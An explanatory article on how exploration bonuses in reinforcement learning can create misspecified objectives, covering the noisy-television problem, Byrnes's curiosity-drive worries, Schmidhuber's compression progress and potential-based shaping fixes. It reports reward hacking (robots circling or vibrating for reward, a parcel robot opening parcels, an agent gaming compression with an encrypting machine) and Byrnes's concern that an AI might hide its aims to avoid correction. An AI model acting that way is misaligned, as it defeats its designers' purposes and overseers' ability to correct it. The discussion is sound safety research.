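# Exploration rewards as a source of misspecified objectives in trained AI agents

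## What exploration rewards are and how they enter training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. An exploration reward is an extra reward that a designer adds to the task reward to steer the agent towards useful experience. Researchers also use the terms exploration bonus, curiosity, and intrinsic reward, though intrinsic reward is a broader term that includes other related rewards. The idea dates from at least the early 1990s. Most work on it concerns video games and simulated robots, and some now concerns language models.

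One worry in AI safety is that a trained agent may end up with an objective nobody intended. An agent trained on the sum of a task reward and an exploration reward can sometimes do well by collecting the exploration reward and neglecting the task. Exploration rewards seem likely to cause this problem because designers can choose them almost freely and the rewards usually change during training.

### States, policies and returns

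The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, describe as a loop. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment returns a new state s′ and a reward r. The new state and reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance.

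A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of changes to its weights. The quantity that learning tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, so a reward of r at every step forever adds up to a return of r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per step gives a return of 100. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

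The task reward represents what the designer wants the agent to do. Researchers also call it the environment reward or extrinsic reward. In a video game, it is usually the score.

### Why agents need help to explore

Learning can only strengthen behaviour that has already been rewarded. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal, it has to reach that goal by chance before it can learn anything, as *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) points out. This can be slow. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) cites a standard test problem, a chain of states, on which one common form of random exploration needs training time that grows exponentially with the number of states.

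The best-known practical case is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, opens doors and avoids traps across 24 rooms on the first level. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent that presses buttons at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million.

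Besides rarity, another difficulty is that many common algorithms ignore the value of gaining information. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed worth 21 a step. A nearby bush has a 10 percent chance of being worth 150 a step and is otherwise worth nothing, and each move between the plants subtracts 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Checking the bush, and returning if it is bare, is worth about 600. But these algorithms compare policies as if the agent's present beliefs would never change. They therefore compare only the weed forever (420) with the bush forever (280), and the caterpillar never checks the bush. An exploration reward is a crude way to add back the missing value of information.

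Exploration rewards can work very well. In experiments by Burda and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm scored 2,497 on the game Montezuma's Revenge without an exploration reward and 8,152 with one, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. On Venture, adding the reward raised the score from 0 to 1,859. It made little difference on Solaris, and on Pitfall! the algorithm found no positive rewards with or without it.

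Agents can learn a good deal even without a task reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments and reported a high degree of alignment between the curiosity objective and the hand-designed rewards of many games. This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect how games are designed. Designers tend to put points where players find new rooms, and other tasks may not reward exploration in the same way.

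### The combined reward and its common forms

Designers can bring in an exploration reward in several ways, and the main one is simple addition:

r = r_task + β·e

Here e is the exploration reward, β is a weight the designer sets, and r is the combined reward the agent trains on. The weight may stay constant, or the designer may lower it over time, as *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) notes. Six forms of e cover most of the literature.

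- Count bonuses pay for rarely visited states: e = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The first visit pays 1, the hundredth 0.1. Since an exact screen image almost never recurs, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced N with a pseudo-count, an estimate that also credits visits to similar states.
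- Prediction error pays for surprise: e = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ(s′) is a numerical summary of the next state and φ̂(s′) is the forecast of it by a model that trains alongside the agent.
- Random network distillation, or RND, pays for unfamiliar observations: e = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖². The network f has random weights that never change, and a second network f̂ learns to copy its output on the states the agent visits. The copy is poor where the agent has seldom been.
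- Entropy bonuses pay for varied action: e = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly over all actions.
- Information gain pays for learning about the environment: e = D[p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h)], where p(θ | h) is the agent's belief about how the environment works, given its history h, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the latest observation has moved that belief.
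- Empowerment pays for being in control: e = max I(a; s′ | s), the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action can carry about what happens next. An agent locked in a small room has little of it, and an agent with the key has more.

### Free choice and dependence on history

As the list shows, designers have a wide choice of exploration rewards. Unlike a task reward, an exploration reward doesn't have to represent something the designer wants, and designers judge it by whether the agent learns faster. They also have wide latitude in choosing its weight. Houthooft and colleagues describe theirs as a setting that controls "the urge to explore", and Bellemare and colleagues chose a weight of 0.05 after trying a coarse range of values. The bonus doesn't have to be a formula. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, a 2026 paper, uses a separate model, Jev,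 to rate the action the agent has just carried out, and the rating enters training as a bonus.

The other feature is that e depends on the past. A task reward is normally the same function of state and action throughout training, but a count bonus changes as the counts rise. Prediction error and RND change as the predicting network learns, information gain changes as the agent updates its beliefs, and an entropy bonus changes with the policy. Researchers call a reward non-stationary when its value for the same state and action changes during training. Empowerment is a partial exception, since it depends only on the state when the environment is known and unchanging.

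Lidayan and colleagues write the added reward as a function of the entire history of states, actions and rewards. They observe that the combined reward is then generally not a valid reward function for the original decision process, which assumes that the past makes no difference. So there may be no single policy that is best for the combined reward throughout training, only one that is best for the reward at a given moment.

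*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) gives the example of a reward that differs between odd and even steps. To an agent that cannot tell odd from even, the reward seems to change for no reason, and no fixed rule for choosing actions from states will be best. The paper's remedy is to add the missing information to the state. For a count bonus, this means adding the visit counts, which makes the bonus a fixed function of what the agent observes. Many designers skip this step, and *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) lists several bonus methods that ignore the non-stationarity of their own bonus.

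### Poor exploration and a changed optimum

An exploration reward can fail to produce useful exploration, or it can change which final behaviour scores best. Discussions often conflate these two problems.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a clear case of poor exploration. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes an irreversible choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes dark. If it plays, the display stays lit, and pressing buttons produces random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Inspection is strictly more informative, because the agent can use the rule to simulate the display but cannot tell from any finite period of silence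 whether the alarm will ring later.

Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection, because the lit display keeps producing varied labels. Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice at every discount factor below 1, and so does empowerment, which rewards the ability to change a digit. Information gain, however, favours inspection. These results concern policies that maximise the bonus exactly, so better learning would not fix the failure, which occurs because the bonus describes useful experience badly.

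A bonus can also fail by having no effect. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that adding one existing exploratory bonus to the training of language models on human preferences does not change the set of resulting policies.

Caron and colleagues warn that an exploration reward that persists can bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the original task. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a robot with an entropy bonus. If overextending its joints allows a wider range of movements, and the bonus for that range outweighs the penalty for damage, the robot earns more total reward by damaging itself. Potential-based shaping, which adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a score given to states, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but most exploration rewards do not have that form. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between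 Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two current bonuses, E3B and NovelD, lack this guarantee and may alter the optimal policy.

The errors can occur separately. A count bonus may make an agent waste time visiting a thousand worthless rooms, but once the rooms are familiar, the goal may still be the best place to end up. An entropy bonus may help the agent find the goal quickly, then keep rewarding random movement when there is nothing left to find.

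Only the changed optimum is misspecification in the usual sense, a gap between what a written reward favours and what its designer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a wrong formal objective as one that leads to harmful results when maximised, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A changed optimum fits that description whenever the behaviour it favours is harmful. Poor exploration leaves the agent short of good data, so it belongs in the paper's separate category of accidents under a correct objective. An agent is reward hacking if it exploits a changed optimum, scoring highly on the written reward while failing to serve the reward's purpose.

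### The noisy television

The standard illustration is an agent in front of a television that shows white noise, an example Pathak and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. No model can predict the next pattern of static, so an agent rewarded for prediction error earns a reward at every step it watches. More data cannot reduce the error, because it comes from randomness in the world. Pathak and colleagues give the leaves of a tree in a breeze as another example.

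Even a small exploration reward can draw an agent away from its goal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and watching the television gives an exploration reward of 0.02 per step after weighting by β. The goal is ten steps away and gives a one-time reward of 1. For simplicity, assume that the walk to the goal gives no exploration reward and that the episode ends when the agent reaches it.

| Behaviour | Task return | Combined return |
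|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Watch television for ever | 0 | 0.02/0.01 = 2 |

Going to the goal earns the most task reward, but watching the television earns more than twice as much combined reward, even though each step of watching gives only a fiftieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Sixty steps of watching are enough to earn more than walking to the goal. Watching for a while and then leaving doesn't help either, because every further step in front of the screen raises the total.

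The agent does best to walk to the goal if the television's bonus is below about 0.009 per step, and to keep watching if it is above that. A designer who picks β by trial and error in rooms without a television can't tell whether the chosen value puts the bonus above or below this threshold. How long the bonus lasts matters as much as its size. If the screen showed one still picture, and the bonus started at 0.02 but was divided by the square root of the number of looks, watching forever would be worth only about 0.33.

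This example contains both errors. The agent explores poorly, because it learns nothing from static. The bonus also changes the optimal behavior. Even if the agent has already mapped the whole building and knows exactly where the goal is, watching still scores 2 and walking still scores 0.904, and further experience won't change this as long as the television keeps producing a bonus. The problem has also occurred in practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a prediction-error bonus repeatedly moved back and forth between two rooms, where random delays in its controls kept the next screen unpredictable.

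A small, steady reward for an intermediate step can outweigh a large, rare reward for the goal, whether or not the smaller reward is meant to encourage exploration. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an agent that spends long stretches in an ordinary state and must pass through a stepping stone, where the reward is −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M. If a designer mistakenly attaches a reward of M/20 to the stepping stone, the best policy under that reward is to stay there. The true average reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible.

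### What the reward favours and what the agent learns

The argument so far has covered which behaviour scores best, but not what a trained agent will go on to do. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes up, here the combined reward. The learned objective is the aim, if there is one, that the trained agent's behaviour serves. The two can differ because training adjusts a policy on the situations that come up, and many policies that behave alike in those situations would behave differently elsewhere.

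In the television example, the agent's learned behaviour can differ from what the training objective favours. An agent that never finds the screen may learn to walk to the goal, although the objective favours watching. An agent that has learned to watch might, in a building with no television, search for flickering lights, go to the corner where the screen used to stand, or walk to the goal after all. The table above doesn't show which it would do. After training, nobody needs to compute r_task or e, but the policy keeps any habits those rewards produced.

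Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, and found that it explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch. An agent trained the same way in a three-dimensional maze learned to walk along corridors instead of bumping into walls, and continued to do so on a new map with new textures. These results are good evidence that exploration rewards can have lasting effects on behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about aims, since an agent that sought novelty and an agent that had only learned to move forward could play in much the same way.

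The task reward can therefore differ from what the designer wants, the combined reward can differ from the task reward, and the objective the agent learns can differ from the combined reward. Adding an exploration reward deliberately creates the second of these differences. Whether the agent then learns the wrong objective depends on how large that difference is, how long it lasts, and what the policy learns in the meantime.

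## The view that exploration rewards are an unguarded route to a wrong objective

Adding an exploration reward makes the combined reward differ from the task reward. On the most pessimistic view, this difference is more dangerous than an ordinary mistake in a task reward, because designers have nothing to check it against. The argument has five premises.

1. Designers choose an exploration reward because it makes agents more capable, and not because they value what it pays for.
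2. No outside standard therefore says which exploration reward is right, as the outcome people want does for a task reward.
3. Highly capable agents need an exploration reward for at least part of their training, so developers will use one.
4. Training on such a reward can leave an agent pursuing what it pays for as an end in itself.
5. An agent with that aim will give up human interests whenever doing so brings in enough novelty or discovery.

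If all five premises are true, developers will keep building agents with an aim nobody wanted, and they won't notice the problem with the usual test of an exploration reward, which is whether it speeds up learning. The first premise fairly describes current practice, but the other four are open to dispute.

### Byrnes on the curiosity drive

Much of the argument comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He writes about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns in ways similar to the brain, and expects programmers to write its reward function by hand. He thinks they will include a curiosity drive, his name for an exploration reward, because the agent won't become capable without one.

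Byrnes argues that an agent at the start of training has not yet learned that information is useful, so something in the reward has to push it towards informative experience. An experienced inventor of solar cells, by contrast, looks things up because that has helped before. Byrnes also cites the work on Montezuma's Revenge and the apparent curiosity of humans and much simpler animals.

This is good evidence that exploration rewards help, but weaker evidence that capable agents need them. The gains varied a lot between Atari games. One reader suggested to Byrnes that developers could start with a language model that already contains a great deal of knowledge and give it goals from the outset, without first rewarding curiosity. Byrnes replied that he had sketched a similar plan.

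He is more confident about the harm. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), he argues that an AGI motivated to satisfy its own curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about much more. If it were curious enough about patterns in the digits of π, it might wipe out humanity and cover the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more digits.

Byrnes gave a more modest example in an online discussion. Another participant had argued that curiosity could help an AI rescue someone from a burning house, because a curious AI would consider every option. Byrnes answered that this concerned whether the rescue would succeed, whereas he was asking whether the AI would try to rescue him at all. He imagined an AI that cared about his welfare but was also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, and so felt torn.

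Curiosity can do harm here even though it isn't the AI's only aim. But if the AI puts enough weight on his welfare, it goes into the house every time, and its curiosity doesn't harm him.

Byrnes thinks the danger could be temporary. Once an AI is sufficiently intelligent, he says, developers could plausibly turn off its curiosity drive without making it less capable. The AI would still consider every way of getting him out of the fire, because it would want him to live and know that considering the options would help. People similarly read very boring books when they need the information in them.

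The other participant worried that an AI without curiosity would miss things, such as a nearby fire hose. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program needs a built-in drive to protect its queen. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, played well without such a drive.

He even expects that turning the drive off would eventually make an AGI more capable, and he considers the problem less serious than parts of alignment that nobody has a plan for. He still worries that developers may wait too long, and that they may be able to find the right moment only by trial and error, which is hard to do safely with systems that might be trying to deceive them. For this to work, turning off the reward would also have to remove any aim the agent had already formed.

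### Curiosity as a means to other goals

One of Byrnes's correspondents argued that curiosity is close to unavoidable in a capable agent, whatever its designers reward. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to adopt the same subgoals, such as gaining knowledge, money and influence. Rewards are rarely as frequent in the real world as in an Atari game, and for nearly any long-term goal, the best short-term strategy is to learn more and gain more control. If so, an agent trained without an exploration reward would still be curious, and adding one might change little.

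However, curiosity that serves another goal can end when that goal is met. An agent that studies a fire to save someone can stop once that person is out, while an agent that values studying fires for its own sake has a reason to keep the fire burning. The correspondent accepted much of this and agreed that such rewards should only get an agent started, not serve as its final goal.

The argument is a stronger objection to the third premise. If agents learn to seek information once they can reason about means and ends, they need an exploration reward only until then, which is also Byrnes's position. The argument also makes the danger look less specific to exploration rewards, since an agent that wanted only a better solar cell might cover the Earth with supercomputers too.

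If an agent values curiosity as an end, the harm depends on what the reward is given for. Byrnes thinks that an agent with only a curiosity drive might study clouds forever, or run a simple pattern-generating program in its head and ignore the outside world. He therefore expects designers to add a second built-in reward for paying attention to people and language.

His example of π works for only some exploration rewards. If an agent is rewarded for prediction error and its model can't learn the pattern, every new digit is a surprise. But a short program can generate all the digits, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) notes in *Driven by Compression Progress*. An agent rewarded for improving its understanding would get a lot of reward for discovering that program and almost none for running it longer.

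### Compression progress as the whole objective

Schmidhuber's own proposal is a reward of this second kind. The agent stores everything it has observed, and a compressor, which can be a neural network, looks for shorter ways to describe the record. Newton's law of gravity, for example, greatly shortens the description of many falling objects. The exploration reward is the number of bits saved when the compressor improves:

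e = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the agent's history so far, p_old and p_new are the compressor before and after the improvement, and C is the number of bits needed to describe the history with a given compressor. A reinforcement learner then chooses actions it expects to lead to further savings.

Rewarding an agent for improving how well it compresses its observations solves the noisy television problem. White noise can't be compressed, so the agent gets no reward from the screen once it has learned this. A dark room gives no reward either, because its description is already as short as it can be. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a world in which red boxes contain new patterns that are easy to learn and blue boxes contain noise. The agent learns to open the next red box.

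In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber notes that many systems also have external problems to solve. He allows for a total reward that combines this reward with an external one, although he concentrates at first on the case where the external reward is zero. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

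He apparently went further in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on the Alignment Forum, he proposed that gains in compressing sensory data were the best and most moral utility function for an AI, meaning the quantity it should try to maximise. He expected this to motivate science and art. This account comes from a critic, and the claim it reports is much stronger than those in the 2008 paper.

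In the question period, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that such an AI would instead build a machine that generates a secret key, uses it to encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key.

Suppose the machine encrypts a million zeros with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like noise, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Once the machine reveals the key, the agent can replace the record with the key and a short note that the data is a million zeros encrypted with it. This takes 256 bits plus a little overhead, so the agent earns a reward of more than 999,000 bits. The machine then picks a new key and starts again. The agent learns nothing about the world beyond the machine, and the rewards continue for as long as the machine runs.

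This machine is in effect a noisy television designed to get around Schmidhuber's solution, because its static becomes compressible on demand. Yudkowsky didn't prove that the machine is the best possible way to earn the reward, but his objection only requires that an agent earn more from it than from science, where discoveries are slow and hard to find.

*Unforeseen maximum* uses the episode to illustrate a general problem. A designer picks a goal because the good options that come to mind score well on it, and misses a bad option that scores better. The article suggests that people miss these options because they tend to search for plans they would like. It adds that the problem may not show up during development, while the AI can't yet carry out the bad option.

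Researchers are still studying compression progress. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) propose it as a guide for self-improving systems that must choose what to learn next. They consider a new object most interesting when it allows shorter descriptions of what the system has already stored, as a revealed key does. They also prove that expected future progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, which would make a machine that regularly releases keys look promising to revisit. However, their proofs concern how far a given string compresses with more computing time, not an agent that makes its own puzzles.

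### When the encryption objection works

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, examines a machine much like Yudkowsky's and credits the idea to Steve Rayhawk. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. This one produces 2ⁿ bits from a seed of n bits. The agent first stores the whole sequence, then looks up the seed and stores only that and the generator. With n = 30, about a billion bits shrink to 30 plus the fixed length of the generator.

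Looks points out that the trick depends on how the agent scores a description. If only length counts and computing time is ignored, the agent can store a short piece of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one fits. It has then compressed the sequence without being told the seed, so learning the seed brings it no reward. If the score includes a penalty that grows with the logarithm of computing time, learning the seed reduces the penalty by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of n, around five bits when n = 30.

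This answers the objection only for agents with enormous computing power. As Looks notes, Schmidhuber designed compression progress for agents with limited resources, which can't try every seed. Any agent people build will have limited resources, so the objection applies to it.

Looks's remedy is to weight the data so that an agent gets reward for compression progress on books or human faces but none for progress on pseudorandom sequences. He calls the result less elegant but perhaps more practical.

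Another remedy is to change what the agent's progress counts towards. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, measure progress on a fixed set of test data that the agent can't choose or alter. If L₀ is the model's average error on that data at the start and L₁, L₂ and so on are its errors after each step, the total reward is

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

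All the middle terms cancel, so the total reward is the starting error minus the final error. If the error starts at 3 and can't fall below 1, the agent can never earn more than 2 in total, however long it runs. The agent earns nothing from Yudkowsky's machine unless working with it improves the model's predictions on the test data.

The guarantee holds only if the agent loses reward when its model gets worse. If the designer rewards improvements without penalizing declines, the agent can repeatedly forget something and relearn it, earning a new reward each time. The guarantee also fails when progress is measured on data the agent has chosen, as in Schmidhuber's proposal. In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, progress measured that way overstated progress on the fixed test by a factor of about 40.

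Both remedies require somebody to decide what is worth learning about. This weakens the second premise, because a designer who chooses the weights or the test data has a standard for the exploration reward, even if a rough one. But the designer can get that choice wrong, just as with a task reward. Some researchers would also like to avoid the choice. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a truly open-ended system can't rely on people to filter its data or set its curriculum.

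### Exploration as one term among several

Yudkowsky's reply was about an AI whose entire objective is compression progress. When the exploration reward is only one term in a combined reward, one might hope that giving it a small enough weight β removes the problem.

Giving the exploration reward a small weight, β, doesn't keep an agent on its task if that reward has no upper limit. Suppose that good work on the task earns 1 per step and almost no compression progress, while running a machine that encrypts zeros earns no task reward. With β = 0.001, running the machine earns more in total once it saves more than 1,000 bits per step. Encrypting 2,000 zeros at a time with a fresh 256-bit key saves about 1,700 bits. Cutting β to one in a million raises the threshold to a million bits per step, or about 125 kilobytes, which is still very little data for a computer.

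Capping the exploration reward works better. If the weighted reward can never exceed 0.01 per step, an agent that can earn 1 per step from the task has no reason to switch to the machine. But the designer has to consider the whole task when setting the cap. In the earlier television example, a bonus of 0.02 per step was enough to outweigh a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, because the agent received the goal reward only once.

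Designers can also watch what the agent does, a check that the second premise leaves out. An agent that spends its time on a television or an encrypting machine will score badly on the task, and the designer can then change the reward and retrain it. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop and credits it with much of the success of reinforcement learning so far. He expects the loop to fail eventually, when an AI can foresee the correction and hide its aims to avoid it.

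Even with today's agents, the check covers only what the designer measures. A robot might earn a task reward for each parcel it sorts, with no penalty for invading privacy, and have no parcels left to sort at night. A capped exploration reward of 0.01 won't distract it from sorting during the day, but at night it earns 0.01 per step for opening the parcels and nothing for standing still. It therefore opens them, and its sorting score stays perfect. The AI in the burning house at least placed some value on Byrnes's welfare, but when the task reward leaves out an interest altogether, even a tiny exploration reward can outweigh it.

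This failure needs no exotic machine, and it is the most plausible way for a small exploration reward to do harm.

### What the view still has to establish

The parcel robot could also go wrong without an exploration reward. It might open parcels to find a missing address, because that would let it sort more of them. *Unforeseen maximum* describes an AI with an ordinary goal, producing smiles, that fills the world with tiny molecular smiley faces. To show that exploration rewards are especially dangerous, a defender of the pessimistic view needs evidence that they go wrong more often than task rewards, or do more damage when they do.

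The harm also has to last, because the pessimistic view is about the agent that people eventually use. Many exploration rewards shrink as the agent learns, and Byrnes expects developers to be able to remove them altogether. If an agent spends the first week of training watching a television and then returns to its task, the designer loses only a week. The pessimistic view therefore requires either that the reward continue or that its effect on the agent remain after the reward is gone.

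The fourth and final premise is that the agent adopts the exploration reward as its own goal. A reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would trigger a large reward in their brains, but they have never come to want it.

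## The view that exploration rewards can be made harmless by construction

An exploration reward doesn't have to represent what designers want, so they can use only forms that provably leave the best policy unchanged. This more hopeful view treats the freedom to choose a reward as a safeguard, while the pessimistic argument treats it as a danger because designers have no outside standard for judging which exploration reward is right.

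Such a proof does not require an account of human values, because it compares the combined reward only with the task reward. Where the proof holds, an agent that maximises the combined reward also maximises the task reward, even if the designer chose a poor bonus or a huge weight β. Designers can also lower β until bad behaviour disappears, or tune it with constrained optimisation, but neither method has a general proof, and a weaker bonus may help less.

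### Potential-based shaping

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two early failures involving robots. A bicycle-riding robot, rewarded for moving towards a goal, learned to ride in small circles, collecting reward whenever it approached the goal but never reaching it. A soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

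The bicycle's loophole exists because progress earns a reward and retreat costs nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, closed it by charging for retreat. The designer gives every state s a score φ(s), called its potential, and adds the discounted change in score at each step:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over a long run, the added rewards sum to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀)

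Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The potentials must be bounded so that the last term shrinks to zero. The combined return is then the task return minus φ(s₀). The agent can't choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

In the television example, the discount factor was 0.99 and the goal, ten steps away, paid 1. Let the spot in front of the screen have a potential of 2, which is what watching forever was worth under the old bonus, and let every other state have 0. Stepping in front of the screen pays 0.99 × 2 − 0 = 1.98. Each further step there pays 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02. Watching forever is therefore worth

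1.98 − 0.02 × (0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1.98 − 1.98 = 0

An agent that walks away loses 2 as it leaves, which also brings its total to zero after discounting. The screen may still attract an untrained agent that has noticed only the 1.98, but no policy gains from it in the long run, and walking to the goal yields 0.904, compared with 0 for the screen. The total would be zero for a potential of any size. With a potential of 2,000, for example, the agent would receive a reward of 1,980 for entering and lose 20 for each step it stayed.

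Ng and colleagues also prove that this form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change to the task reward, apart from rescaling it, may produce worse policies. A bonus outside this form can still be harmless in a particular case. Walking to the goal remained the best policy when the flat television bonus was below about 0.009 per step, but finding that threshold required knowing the goal's distance and reward.

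A later result helps explain why potentials have such mild effects. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that, for several common algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of future reward are the potentials. A potential of 2 at the television therefore works like a mistaken first guess that the television is worth 2, which experience can correct.

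### Potentials that change during training

Most exploration rewards depend on what the agent has already seen, which a fixed score for each state can't express. Forbes and colleagues credit Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko with extending the result in 2012 to potentials that vary with time:

F = γφ(s′, t′) − φ(s, t)

The terms still cancel as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the potential added when it entered. Suppose the television's potential falls from 2 to 1 while the agent is watching. If the next step subtracts the original 2, the terms cancel. If it subtracts only 1, the agent keeps about 1 in extra reward.

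Episodes of limited length cause another problem. After N steps the added rewards sum to γᴺφ(s_N) − φ(s₀), and the agent's behaviour affects the final state s_N. In a 20-step episode, an agent that is still watching television at the end keeps 0.99²⁰ × 2 ≈ 1.64, which is more than the 0.904 for reaching the goal. In 2017 Marek Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero at the last step, which removes the γᴺφ(s_N) term. Lidayan and colleagues point out that Devlin and Kudenko's proof omits the episodic case.

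One published guarantee turned out to be false. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues described a way to translate any reward function into potentials that the system learns as it goes, with the same guarantee that the best policy would not change. Behboudian and Harutyunyan were among the researchers who later corrected this claim. According to Forbes and colleagues, the first action in a run stays optimal but later ones may not. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues proposed a replacement method that restores the guarantee by fading the added reward to zero during training, so the system trains without it from then on.

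In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) give the agent its ordinary exploration reward until the last step of each episode, then deduct everything it has collected, adjusted for discounting. If an agent collects 0.02 on each of the first 19 steps of a 20-step episode, the deduction on the last step is about 0.42. This is more than the 0.38 it collected because later rewards are discounted more heavily, so the deduction has to be larger to cancel the earlier rewards. The discounted exploration rewards therefore sum to zero under every policy.

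The method works for count bonuses, prediction error and random network distillation. It doesn't cover most forms of empowerment, because the proof assumes that a bonus never depends on the agent's future actions. The same group later developed a wider family of methods, Generalized Reward Matching, and proved that it includes every potential-based reward.

A bonus that adds nothing to the total reward can still help an agent explore. Forbes and colleagues explain that the deduction cancelling the bonus comes so late that an agent has trouble connecting it with the behaviour that caused it. The agent therefore seeks novelty at first, and stops only as it learns that novelty doesn't increase its total reward. The proof that the bonus is harmless describes an agent that has already learned this, so it doesn't cover the period when the bonus is useful.

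Because of the late deduction, the agent may also learn early in training that places it reaches near the end of an episode are bad, though these are often the places a designer wants it to explore. A normalised version reduces this effect by subtracting the average past bonus from each new one, so that bonuses and deductions both average about zero.

### What the correction does to trained agents

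Forbes and colleagues tested the method on DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. They used a count bonus at three settings. At the setting where it most often changed the best policy, the results were:

| Training reward | Steps of training before convergence | Average steps to finish an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
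| Deduction, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Deduction, not normalised | never converged | 634.7 |
| No bonus | never converged | 634.8 |

The normalised method learned almost five times as fast as the plain bonus here and finished with shorter routes. The version without normalisation has the same guarantee but did no better than using no bonus. At the mildest setting, the agent without a bonus ended with the shortest routes (35.9 steps, against 36.4 with the normalised method and 37.3 with the plain bonus), although it took the longest to learn them.

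In Cliff Walking, another small grid, an agent with random network distillation never reached the goal. The normalised deduction restored its score to that of an agent with no bonus. This clearly repaired the harm, but in that environment the designer could have left the bonus out. Curiosity bonuses can also reduce performance where they aren't needed. In the smallest maze tested in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026), an agent with a prediction-error bonus did slightly worse than one without.

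A broader test gave mixed results. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a count, entropy or prediction-error bonus, each with and without Generalized Reward Matching. Earlier studies had often used environments that agents can't learn without a bonus, so there was no normal behaviour to compare with. This study mostly used maps that agents can learn without one, and trained ten agents for each combination of map and method.

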